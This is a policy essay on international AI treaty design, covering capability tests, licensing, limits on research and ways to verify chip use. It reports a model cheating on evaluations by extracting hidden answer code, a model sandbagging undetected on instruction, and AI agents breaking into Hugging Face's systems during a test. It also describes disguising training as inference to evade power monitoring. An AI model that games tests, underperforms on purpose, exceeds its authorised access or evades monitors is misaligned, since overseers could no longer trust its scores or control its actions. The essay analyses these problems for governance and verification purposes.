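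Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 34. Some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

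These results support different readings of the words a treaty would depend on. OpenAI's definition requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, but its trials covered only one browser and one operating system. A government that wanted to keep a model like Astra in service could cite Irregular's findings, while its rival could cite OpenAI's. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, but a state with more to lose might not do the same.

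Reaching the Critical level did not stop development. OpenAI encrypted Astra's saved weights, monitored every use of the model with tools, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the new safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with forbidden attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other filters behind the model's own refusals.

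OpenAI had also paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both that incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards. The company restarted the large run it had paused on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. Outside testers supplied evidence, an internal advisory group made a recommendation on the release, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

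### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic divides this danger into two levels, CB-1 for the production of known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It reasons that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and shares several weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. These weaknesses make it a poor substitute for scarce human experts. The conclusion is plausible, but anyone who doubted Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.1 would have the same reason to doubt this one.

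Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) adds that researchers whose work these safeguards obstruct can apply for verified access, and that the company sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model.

Anthropic can also relax such safeguards without changing a model's level. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%. The aim was to stop blocking harmless questions, and some virology and toxicology requests remained blocked. Anthropic may well have been right, but a treaty partner would want to know beforehand.

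OpenAI uses a similar division. Its High level concerns a novice working with a known pathogen, and its Critical level an expert working on a new one. Unlike Anthropic's summary, its system card gives a provisional mark for each test:

| What the model has to do | Level | Astra's best score | Provisional mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find errors in laboratory procedures | High | 48% | 36% |
| Predict how mutations change a human protein | Critical | 0.40 | 0.60 |
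| Predict which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells | Critical | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predict which altered gene-therapy viruses will assemble | Critical | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Predict how viruses of bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | Critical | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI set the mark for laboratory errors at the 80th percentile score of twelve experts it tested. For three of the four Critical tests, it relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says that setting these marks is difficult. The marks are still better than general impressions, because another government could repeat the tests and argue about the numbers.

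These tests measure related skills, but none of them shows that a model can help someone make a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. He would prefer evidence that could justify a pause on its own, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can do the work with a model's help. Such a trial could take months, and organisers would have to substitute harmless materials for dangerous ones.

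### Automated AI research

The most important models for a treaty that aims to prevent superintelligence would be those that can do AI research. OpenAI tested Astra on 41 faults from the company's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra fixed 32, but this was below the company's provisional threshold for a High rating. Fixing faults is only part of research, so a model could cross this threshold and still be unable to run a research programme.

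Anthropic also looks at the outcome, and found that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers and that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. To identify such a doubling, somebody has to estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI. Suppose a company makes a year's progress in six months while increasing its staff by half and doubling its number of chips. Its managers could credit most of the gain to the new staff and chips, while foreign inspectors could credit it to the models. Settling the question would require years of internal records.

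Anthropic sought outside views from two organisations, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks. METR was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR signed off on it. METR states that it did not aim to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold. These terms are reasonable for advice to a company, but a rival state would not accept an inspection report that the inspected party had helped to edit.

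Companies can also rewrite the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, part of a third-party record of company policies, describes an earlier change. The CB-2 threshold had covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support, and the revision limited it to models that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

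Although Anthropic called this a clarification, it seems to raise the threshold, because a model could help such a team a good deal without being able to replace a leading specialist. Under a treaty, neither side should be able to make a change like this alone.

### Why the same model gets different results

Much of the evidence about automated research comes from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures the length by how long the task takes a skilled person. It gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve of roughly this form:

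p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The method works well while a model still fails many of the longest tasks. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and β is 0.6. A model that completes 60% of them has a horizon of about 31 hours, and one that completes 80% has a horizon of about 161, so a few extra successes can multiply the result by five. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Six months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

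Capability limits are harder to apply to a model that cheats on tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. If a treaty set the limit at 40 hours, a working week, the model would be well below it by the first count and far above it by the second. Neither figure is obviously right, because cheating doesn't show that a model can do the task, but breaking into a test's hidden files is a worrying ability in itself.

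What a model can do also depends on its tools. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, describes a test in which one experimental set of supporting software helped the model achieve a 427-fold speed-up. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. The post argues that, because the tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of autonomy, Anthropic based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on general impressions. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi made the same complaint about a later model, writing that the autonomy tests "are fully saturated and they're going on vibes".

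Time limits can have a similar effect. If OpenAI had stopped its browser trial after 24 hours, it would have recorded a failure. Refusals also lower scores. On the test of laboratory errors, Astra's score rises from 48% to 63% after an adjustment for questions it refused to answer. A treaty should use the higher figure, because anyone who steals the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

Some high scores are misleading because the model has seen similar material before. Astra scored 100% on a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used another published flaw it recalled. OpenAI then built a private test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Treaty tests would likewise have to stay secret and change often, which would make it harder for states to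 check that the tests are fair.

A model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Anthropic's risk report acknowledges that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform undetected when told to. Astra was following an instruction, so the result doesn't show that it usually does this. But it weakens Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test is probably safe, which holds only if the model was trying. A government could also train its model to fail. To check for this, inspectors would need the weights, or at least the right to train a copy on the test tasks and see whether its score jumps.

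Finally, the tests can be dangerous. The break-in at Hugging Face began as a cyber evaluation, and Astra's trials produced working attacks on widely used software. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and kept the product names secret. In a joint inspection, American and Chinese officials would both learn how to attack that software. A treaty would need sealed test sites and a rule that testers report every flaw to the software's maintainers before either government can use it.

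### Whether to limit abilities or computation

These problems help explain why the MIRI draft relies on FLOP, which inspectors can check while a run is under way, whereas capability tests come later. OpenAI first suspected that Astra might be Critical after tests from the previous few days, and only then applied some of its strongest protections. During those few days, a thief could have stolen a model that was better at cyberattack than OpenAI knew.

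The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to which abilities it has. According to thezvi, Anthropic deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks. The resulting model roughly matched Anthropic's Fable 5 on much everyday work but could not chain attacks together as well as Mythos 5, though thezvi suspects that its smaller size also played a part. Under a FLOP limit, that choice would not have counted in Anthropic's favor. Capability thresholds also don't become looser as algorithms improve. If developers learn to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, it will still cross the threshold, provided that somebody tests it.

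The choice also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Righetti's proposal assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues report that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil instead argue that developers should provide "affirmative evidence of safety". With today's tests, the first rule would let many dangerous models through and the second would stop almost all models. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe.

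In practice, both companies work somewhere between the two. Anthropic "treats" Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, and OpenAI began strengthening its protections when it could no longer rule out the Critical level. A treaty could likewise impose duties once tests fail to rule out a dangerous ability, and lift them only if better evidence rules it out. This would favour caution without requiring anyone to prove that a model is safe in every respect.

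### Using computation to decide which models to test

Drafters can combine a FLOP threshold with a limit on dangerous capabilities, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty does. The threshold can then be fairly crude, because exceeding it leads to a test rather than a ban.

Suppose a treaty of this kind had required OpenAI to test Astra when its training compute reached 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, and again each time the total doubled. If OpenAI used the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed, the first round of tests would have come after three days and the sixth, at 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, after 94. Training would have finished at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after about 146 days.

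METR had ten business days to test Opus 5.5, but testing for that long would be too slow for the early rounds. In two weeks, the chips would add nearly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the run would pass the second and third rounds before the first results came back. Pausing for two weeks at all six rounds would add 12 weeks to a five-month run. For the first four rounds, it would be better to use automated tests that take a few hours, and to pause for full tests only at the last two. That would add four weeks, plus the time to test the finished model.

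A half-trained model often can't follow instructions or use tools, so testers would have to give each copy some quick post-training before testing it. They would also have to keep testing during the developer's own post-training, which can add abilities that earlier tests did not reveal.

The treaty would then need a rule for each result. In this example, reaching a lower line means that the developer must secure the weights, screen users and report incidents. Reaching an upper line means that training stops and nobody may run the model outside a test site until the parties agree on what to do with it. If testers get different results, the highest one counts until the developer can explain it away. The published findings on Astra would lead to these outcomes:

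| Ability | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Broke into a hardened browser and operating system for OpenAI, but no fully hardened target for Irregular | Upper line reached |
| Known biological weapons | Beat the expert mark on laboratory errors | Lower line reached |
| New biological weapons | Below all four provisional marks | Neither line reached, test again after further training |
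| AI research | Solved 32 of 41 research faults, below OpenAI's mark | Neither line reached, test again with better tools |

Under these rules, Astra would not have gone on sale on 3 September. OpenAI released it with safeguards because its own framework allows that. The same test results can therefore lead to a halt or a launch, depending on the consequence the drafters attach to them. The drafters should settle that consequence before they know whose model it will apply to first.

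A test with too few cases can also miss a dangerous model. Suppose the cyber test has 20 hardened targets and a single successful attack puts a model over the upper line. A model that can break into one target in ten would still have a 12% chance of failing on all 20. With 40 targets, the chance would fall to 1.5%. Each target can take many hours and a large amount of inference, so the treaty would have to guarantee the testers enough chips and time.

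A FLOP trigger would still miss small models distilled from much stronger ones. The treaty should therefore require tests for any model trained on the outputs of a model that has already crossed a capability threshold, and let inspectors require tests of other models when they have good reason for suspicion.

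## Deciding who may train and use advanced models, and under what safeguards

Even a strict treaty leaves some training legal, so drafters have to decide who may do it. The MIRI draft would let anyone train below 10²² FLOP. Above that level, proposals range from forbidding training to licensing any company that passes an inspection. Drafters also need rules for using finished models, because a hospital or an army that could never train a model may still want to use one.

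### Who may train above the free tier

The MIRI draft would bar everyone from training models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues defend this ban by arguing that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align very advanced AI systems, meaning to make them pursue the goals people intend. A licence would therefore certify something no inspector can check. A ban also treats every company alike, because any training run above the limit is a violation.

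The ban might have to last for decades, leaving parties without better models while a secret project kept working. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders could one day have to weigh the risk of such a project against the risk of ending the agreement and building ASI themselves. Their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a globally monitored development project, so a treaty that starts with a ban may need another arrangement later.

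Licensing would let companies keep developing advanced models under a regulator. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that AI is advancing much faster than political institutions can react. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants qualified outsiders to test models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. A government agency could block or withdraw a model, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. People would still get better models, and companies would have a reason to invest in safety to keep their licences.

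AI models are harder to inspect than aircraft. Engineers know how aircraft fail, and they can load a wing until it breaks. After weeks of tests on GPT-6 Astra, a government could still have argued either way about whether the model met OpenAI's definition of Critical. Inspection before release can also come too late, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A treaty would have to require the licence before training, and each country would need some reason to trust the other's regulator.

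Plan A would have several companies in several countries develop advanced AI at the same pace, so that no single company or country would hold the only advanced model. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its goal of "scaling slowly and safely towards superintelligence". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin. The attraction is that the United States and China could each take time over safety without worrying that the other was cutting corners, as Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains.

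But somebody has to decide when everyone may take the next step. In the Plan A scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning while people use it. Chinese regulators consider it safe, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until both countries agree to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that international agreements exist to replace such contests with a procedure, and that governments would hesitate to sign one that didn't. The Plan A team replies that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and that they would welcome a better design.

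Their reply doesn't address the prediction that governments would refuse to sign. Forbidding disputed methods by default until both regulators accept them would help. Either country could then block progress, but both would know this beforehand, and that is tolerable in a plan designed to go slowly.

A joint international project would remove the race by making everyone else's large training runs illegal. Inspectors would not have to judge those runs case by case. A joint project could also be more secure. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) discusses a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across cognitive tasks. It cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights. A joint laboratory could have that help from the start.

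A joint laboratory would also put all the work in one place, so a single theft or bad decision could affect the whole world. Scientists from rival countries would learn the most advanced methods by working there, and their governments would keep that knowledge if the project broke up. The laboratory would have more time to solve the alignment problem than companies in a race, but it would start out knowing no more than they do about how to solve it.

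Finally, a treaty could make exceptions for narrow uses, and both MIRI texts allow them for medicine and self-driving cars. An exception could permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP or approve smaller runs by default. A model that reads X-rays can save lives without being able to plan a cyberattack, and allowing such models would give countries with no frontier company some benefit from the treaty.

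Developers often make a specialised model by post-training a general one, so an exception for specialised models could admit a medical model that still writes excellent computer code. The exception should therefore exclude any model that scores better at programming or AI research than a small unrestricted model, however useful it is to doctors.

These options can be combined. A ban with tested exceptions best suits a treaty meant to halt development. A treaty meant to slow development could combine national licences with a common pace, as long as neither government could raise the pace alone. A joint project is harder to justify as a first step, because rivals would have to share their most valuable secrets before they had learned to trust each other's inspections.

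### One application under the book version

Suppose a group of hospitals in Brazil wants to train a new language model to summarise patient records. Training a model with 30 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens of text would take 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about a third of the ban threshold but 36 times the reporting threshold. On 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed, training would take ten and a half days.

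Under the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Brazil's government would report the run to the treaty's agency before it began, including all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP. The agency would also approve in advance a set of small changes that the engineers might make during the run. Engineers need to adjust a run that is going badly, but the treaty should limit the combined effect of the changes, or a developer could gradually turn the approved method into a different one. Inspectors would also have to check that the chips were running the submitted code.

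Agency staff would then have supervised access to the data, with protection against copying and a log of who had looked at it. The agency could refuse the run if its staff didn't get enough access. Staff could read only a small part of the data, because two trillion tokens are about 1.5 trillion words, which would take one person more than 11,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. They would have to use search software and read samples.

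A dishonest developer could exploit this by adding answers from a frontier model and labelling them as clinical notes. If one document in a thousand came from that model, staff would need to read about 3,000 random documents for a 95% chance of seeing one, and they would still have to recognise it.

An application would count as approved if the agency didn't reply within 30 days. A state could abuse this rule by filing hundreds of applications at once. If the agency could review 50 a month and received 200, it would approve 150 unread unless it gave notice that it needed more time.

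However, the agency could extend the period as often as it liked, so an honest applicant might wait for months. Brazil could appeal to the agency's director or executive council against "excessive" delay, which the treaty doesn't define. Even the first 30 days would be nearly three times as long as the training. If the hospitals kept their chips reserved at two dollars an hour each, those 30 days would cost $1.4 million, compared with about $500,000 for the training itself.

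Once training began, the agency could ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. The hospitals' run might well finish before anyone had tested the first checkpoint. If the agency saw "worrisome" abilities or behaviour, it could pause this run or a whole class of runs until it considered them safe. Because this power covers training, it would come too late for a finished model. Yet one bad result could halt the training of every medical model, with no fixed date for reconsidering the pause.

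The agency could test the finished model too, but the treaty describes these tests as a way to decide whether to revise its limits. The procedure doesn't require the hospitals to wait for the results. A better rule would forbid releasing any reported model until the agency had tested it, and would make each pause expire unless the agency renewed it and gave reasons.

The MIRI draft would prevent silent approval by requiring written consent from the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either could refuse or demand changes, with no deadline. An unrelated dispute between the two governments could therefore leave the Brazilian hospitals waiting indefinitely. Both governments would also receive information about the run that the agency in the book version would keep confidential unless it found a violation. Drafters could give inspectors 60 days, allow one extension of the same length,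 and then require a written decision that the applicant could appeal.

### Safeguards that others have proposed

Several other safeguards could fill gaps in this procedure. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic has committed to admitting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised to do the same. These evaluators can watch a model during training and while staff are using it, not only when it is ready for sale. This would have helped with the hospitals' short run, in which a ten-day delay would have made any checkpoint out of date.

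Under a treaty, each government would want evaluators it trusts inside the other's companies. The MIRI draft would place American and Chinese auditors in selected high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories. They would be well placed to steal methods as well as find violations, so both governments should have to approve each auditor, and auditors should report only on questions the governments had agreed on beforehand.

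In September 2026, OpenAI asked for safety cases before large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will be acceptably safe in specified conditions. It gives evaluators particular claims to check. If a developer argued that a run was safe because the model would not be able to automate AI research, and a checkpoint turned out to be able to, the case would fail and training could stop.

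The developer has to make this argument before anyone can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. The Plan A scenario acknowledges that continual learning would add another problem, because the model may gain new abilities after testers have examined it. A safety case should therefore name the results that would disprove it, and the developer should have to write a new one whenever the model changes substantially.

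Plan A relies more on openness. Companies would publish nearly all their research, including algorithms, code and documentation, but would keep the weights and much of the training data private. Outside scientists could then check a safety case, and foreign regulators could see a new method soon after its discovery. Plan A accepts this unusual degree of commercial openness because companies can use secrecy to hide both dangerous work and weak safety arguments.

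Publishing also lets a secret project learn what works. The AI Futures Project announced the plan online, and a critic in the debate there proposed the opposite policy, under which only researchers with security clearance would learn about advanced methods and passing them on would be a serious crime. A co-author of the plan replied that this would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, but was open to stricter limits if governments could reduce that problem. Another participant asked what would happen if researchers found an extremely efficient way to build ASI. The US and Chinese governments would both know the method, and either could use it without telling the other.

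Neither policy would keep such a discovery safe for long. Openness works better in a treaty that lets development continue, because outsiders need evidence to judge each new step. During a halt, companies should publish test results and safety failures, but publishing better training methods would defeat the purpose of the research limits.

Protection against theft matters under every option. A rival that steals a model's weights avoids all the work of training it, while published research saves only some of that work. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in eight bits, fills about a terabyte, which a thief could send through a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the laboratory limited outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights to ten megabits per second, the transfer would take more than nine days, and guards would have time to notice it.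 This limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk, so the treaty would need rules for people and buildings as well as networks.

### Limits on research

A treaty that restricts only training runs leaves scientists free to find methods that need less computation. *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It would restrict any improvement in how frontier models are created that makes the models more capable or makes AI more efficient to develop or use. It would also cover training spread across many sites, training on consumer hardware, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. The agency would classify this work as either "controlled" research, which governments would monitor and open to review, or "banned" research.

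Scher and colleagues later narrowed these categories to work that would materially advance progress toward ASI or undermine inspections. They would leave research on specific applications unrestricted unless it advanced general abilities. Suppose a software change lets an existing model run on half the electricity. The book version would restrict this work because it makes AI more efficient to use. The MIRI draft would probably allow it because it doesn't improve the model's abilities or reduce the cost of training a new one.

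Both texts leave a gap around finished models. Their definitions of the methods used to create frontier models exclude methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the limits should also cover advances in inference, but their article refers to methods for training. Better supporting software can greatly improve a model's results, so the annex would have to specify whether the limits cover such improvements.

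Enforcement looks possible partly because few people know how to build a frontier model. Scher and colleagues give these estimates:

| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People attending top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
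| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

One estimate of the technical staff is based on the 2,708 contributors named by six AI developers, with an allowance for companies that don't publish such lists. David Luan, who led an AI research laboratory at Amazon, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large computing budget.

About 45 teams, each working 220 days a year, could give 5,000 people two day-long interviews annually. Covering everyone at the conferences would take more than 600 teams. The wider group matters because the next important idea may come from outside the large companies, and Scher and colleagues concede that a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. The work may also need fewer people as models improve. Astra has already fixed 32 of 41 faults from OpenAI's own experiments,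 and monitoring people's employment would not detect thousands of copies of a model doing such work.

Governments could offer researchers other work as well as threatening penalties. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the International Science and Technology Center helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes paid positions in safer research for former AI developers, which would also make them more expensive for a country outside the treaty to recruit. The team's proposed treaty would forbid citizens and companies of member countries from helping with banned research anywhere, so moving abroad would not make the work legal.

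The ban would be hard to word. One reader of the MIRI draft suggested letting researchers declare a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact, but not a broad one, such as predicting text. Such a rule might have allowed research on the transformer, which Google researchers first presented mainly as a better way to translate between languages.

The same reader suggested banning any system that other researchers could copy into a different field with good results. This would have caught the transformer, but only after somebody had tried it in another field. A drafter replied that the team didn't yet have good answers about the details. A committee could decide doubtful cases, but researchers and companies would constantly press it to allow more. It might also claim to have drawn a clear boundary when it had not.

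Both texts also face a strong objection on grounds of scientific freedom. They would forbid people to teach or publish banned research, and neither explains how this would apply to methods already in textbooks. Work on making models safer often uses the same methods as work on making them more capable, so a broad ban could slow the safety research that the halt is meant to allow time for. It is also uncertain whether such a ban would be legal in the United States. The US Atomic Energy Act restricts some nuclear information even if a private citizen produces it, but in 1979 the government dropped a case that might have tested whether this violates freedom of speech.

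Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that if training kept needing less computing power, even home computers could become dangerous, and monitoring those would be much more intrusive than limiting one field of science. Their argument is persuasive unless most new methods work only at large scale. In that case, limits on chips would already slow progress, and a research ban would add less. One contributor to Plan A thinks heavily restricting the supply of computing power could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if algorithmic research continued.

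Drafters should therefore start by limiting funding, large experiments and work that would help people evade inspection. They could also restrict publication of results that reveal a practical method of cheap training, but leave ordinary teaching alone. This would miss some discoveries made by small groups. A wider ban would probably miss many of them too, and it would give thousands of scientists a reason to oppose the treaty.

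### Who may use the models

A non-party could not normally buy AI chips under the MIRI draft, but its companies could still rent chips in a member country, where inspectors would monitor them. Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could also forbid such rentals, or stop non-parties from using AI models over the internet, if the first restrictions were not enough. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would encourage countries to join by giving members access to shared computing clusters for socially useful work. It would also have members ban imports of AI services from non-parties, whose companies could otherwise charge less by ignoring safety rules.

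Offering models to non-parties is safer than renting them chips. A customer who sends questions to a model can't change its weights, while one who rents chips chooses the software and could divide a prohibited training run among providers in several countries. Parties could sell ordinary model access to non-parties but rent chips only to each other. A poor country that had not yet joined would still have useful AI, and the prospect of renting chips would give its government a reason to join.

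Armed forces are unlikely to send secret questions to a company's servers, so they will want their own copies of a model. Neither MIRI text forbids them to use permitted models, but a thief could steal any extra copy, or a military laboratory could train it further. A treaty could let armed forces run approved models in registered facilities, under the same training limits as everyone else. If it exempted them from those limits, each country could legally continue its strongest AI programme within its armed forces.

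Universities can do useful safety research but may lack the chips and weights to do it well. The book version gives governments no access to models that others have trained unless the owner agrees, and it gives academics no separate right of access. Companies could therefore refuse access to scientists who had criticised them. The treaty could instead let approved researchers study a model at a monitored site, without removing the weights, and publish their findings once the developer has had a fixed period to repair any dangerous flaw.

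Governments have already begun to decide who may use a model. In June 2026, the US government vetted early customers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Vetting is practical for a limited release. If each check took an official two hours, vetting a hundred customers would take 200 hours, but vetting a million would take more than a thousand officials a year. A model that is safe only if the government vets every customer should therefore not go on general sale.

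The case also shows why a treaty would need common rules. If American officials vetted the customers of an American model, a Chinese hospital or a French security company that was refused access might suspect commercial or political motives. Parties could agree on the grounds for refusal, such as links to a weapons programme or an inability to protect the system, and let foreign applicants appeal to a panel with members from other countries.

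### Whether licensing concentrates power

Any system for deciding who may train gives power to the people who decide. Licences could protect large companies from new competitors, since months of paperwork burden a small company more than a large one. Séb Krier objects that under Plan A a small elite would choose which research to permit and would limit the supply of computing power, so that those who controlled it could charge more. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that the plan would not create a central planner. It says that American and Chinese regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous research, and that the public could see the evidence because the research would be open.

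Another danger, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that governments could read what people ask their AI systems. By the critique's account, Plan A would let at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide serve consumers without storing their conversations, one millionth of a total that might reach 100 billion. Plan A's authors reply that the plan could work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would be worse without a deal because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it.

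Scher and colleagues respond similarly to the charge that their treaty would help authoritarian governments. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would decide how to use it, and that a halt would prevent this and give societies time to create proper oversight. This comparison is convincing to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who expects gradual progress by many companies would think the treaty concentrates power in a way that might otherwise never happen.

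Some precautions would make sense on either view. Licences could expire after a few years, regulators could publish their reasons, and a company with a licensed model could be required to serve competitors on the same terms as its own divisions. The treaty itself should limit what inspectors may read, so that a government that ignored the limits would be violating it. That would not help if the United States and China agreed to drop the limits. Only courts, voters and other member states could then object, and the other member states would have little power to do so if the treaty gave every important decision to those two governments.

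## Checking what declared chips are doing

Most drafts would let people run models on declared chips but limit how much they train there. Inspectors must therefore work out whether the chips are training models or running them. They must do this without copying the owner's weights, code or customer data, because no state would admit inspectors who could leave with its best model.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors at a known data centre have to confirm both that the declared work took place as described and that the chips did nothing else. The second is harder to confirm, because an operator could do the declared work on most of the chips and forbidden work on the rest.

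### How training differs from serving customers

A chip serving a chatbot first reads the customer's prompt, which keeps its arithmetic circuits busy. It then writes the reply one token at a time and spends much of that time waiting for weights from memory. Requests arrive irregularly, so the combined power use of thousands of chips has no steady rhythm. In a large training run, the chips all pause after each step to exchange results, so their power use drops together, roughly once a second.

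Inspectors can look for these differences without examining any software. The table draws on assessments by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart, and on experiments from 2026.

| Method | What it can establish | What a rival might learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Declared chips are present, and unpowered ones stay off | The site's layout and equipment | Available now |
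| Power measurements | Whether power use fits the declared work | How busy the site is and what kind of work it does | Can be retrofitted, but tested only on single chips and in simulations |
| Limits on links | Separate groups of chips can't efficiently train one model together | Very little | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Parts of the model, if the tap leaks | Some versions can be retrofitted, after more research |
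| Re-running work | Sampled jobs took place as declared | Weights, code and customer data, if the trusted site leaks | Needs a computing site that both sides trust |
| Security features on chips | Which programs and models a chip ran | Little if the security holds, a great deal if it fails | Basic versions exist, but ones that could resist a state need years of work |

### Inspectors, cameras and staff

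Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave, but cameras can't show what software the chips are running. Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors who could read an operator's code for a few days would know which jobs were training, and could use recordings of those jobs to recognise similar ones later.

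Employees can also report violations. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence as separate layers of verification, and note that whistleblower programmes need no new technology. The success of these programmes depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### Reading the power supply

Gargiulo and Kulp showed in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026) that the current entering a chip can reveal what kind of work it is doing. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Software trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training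 data.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a check for the brief dip in power when a chip updates its weights raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an operator using them would need more chips or more time.

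This approach requires examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work (reading prompts, writing replies and sitting idle) and had software flag anything that looked different. In tests on one H200, using a small model with 168 million weights, the software flagged at least 99.9% of recordings of training, including five disguises it had not encountered before. On the test day it also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among chatbot work, typically within three seconds.

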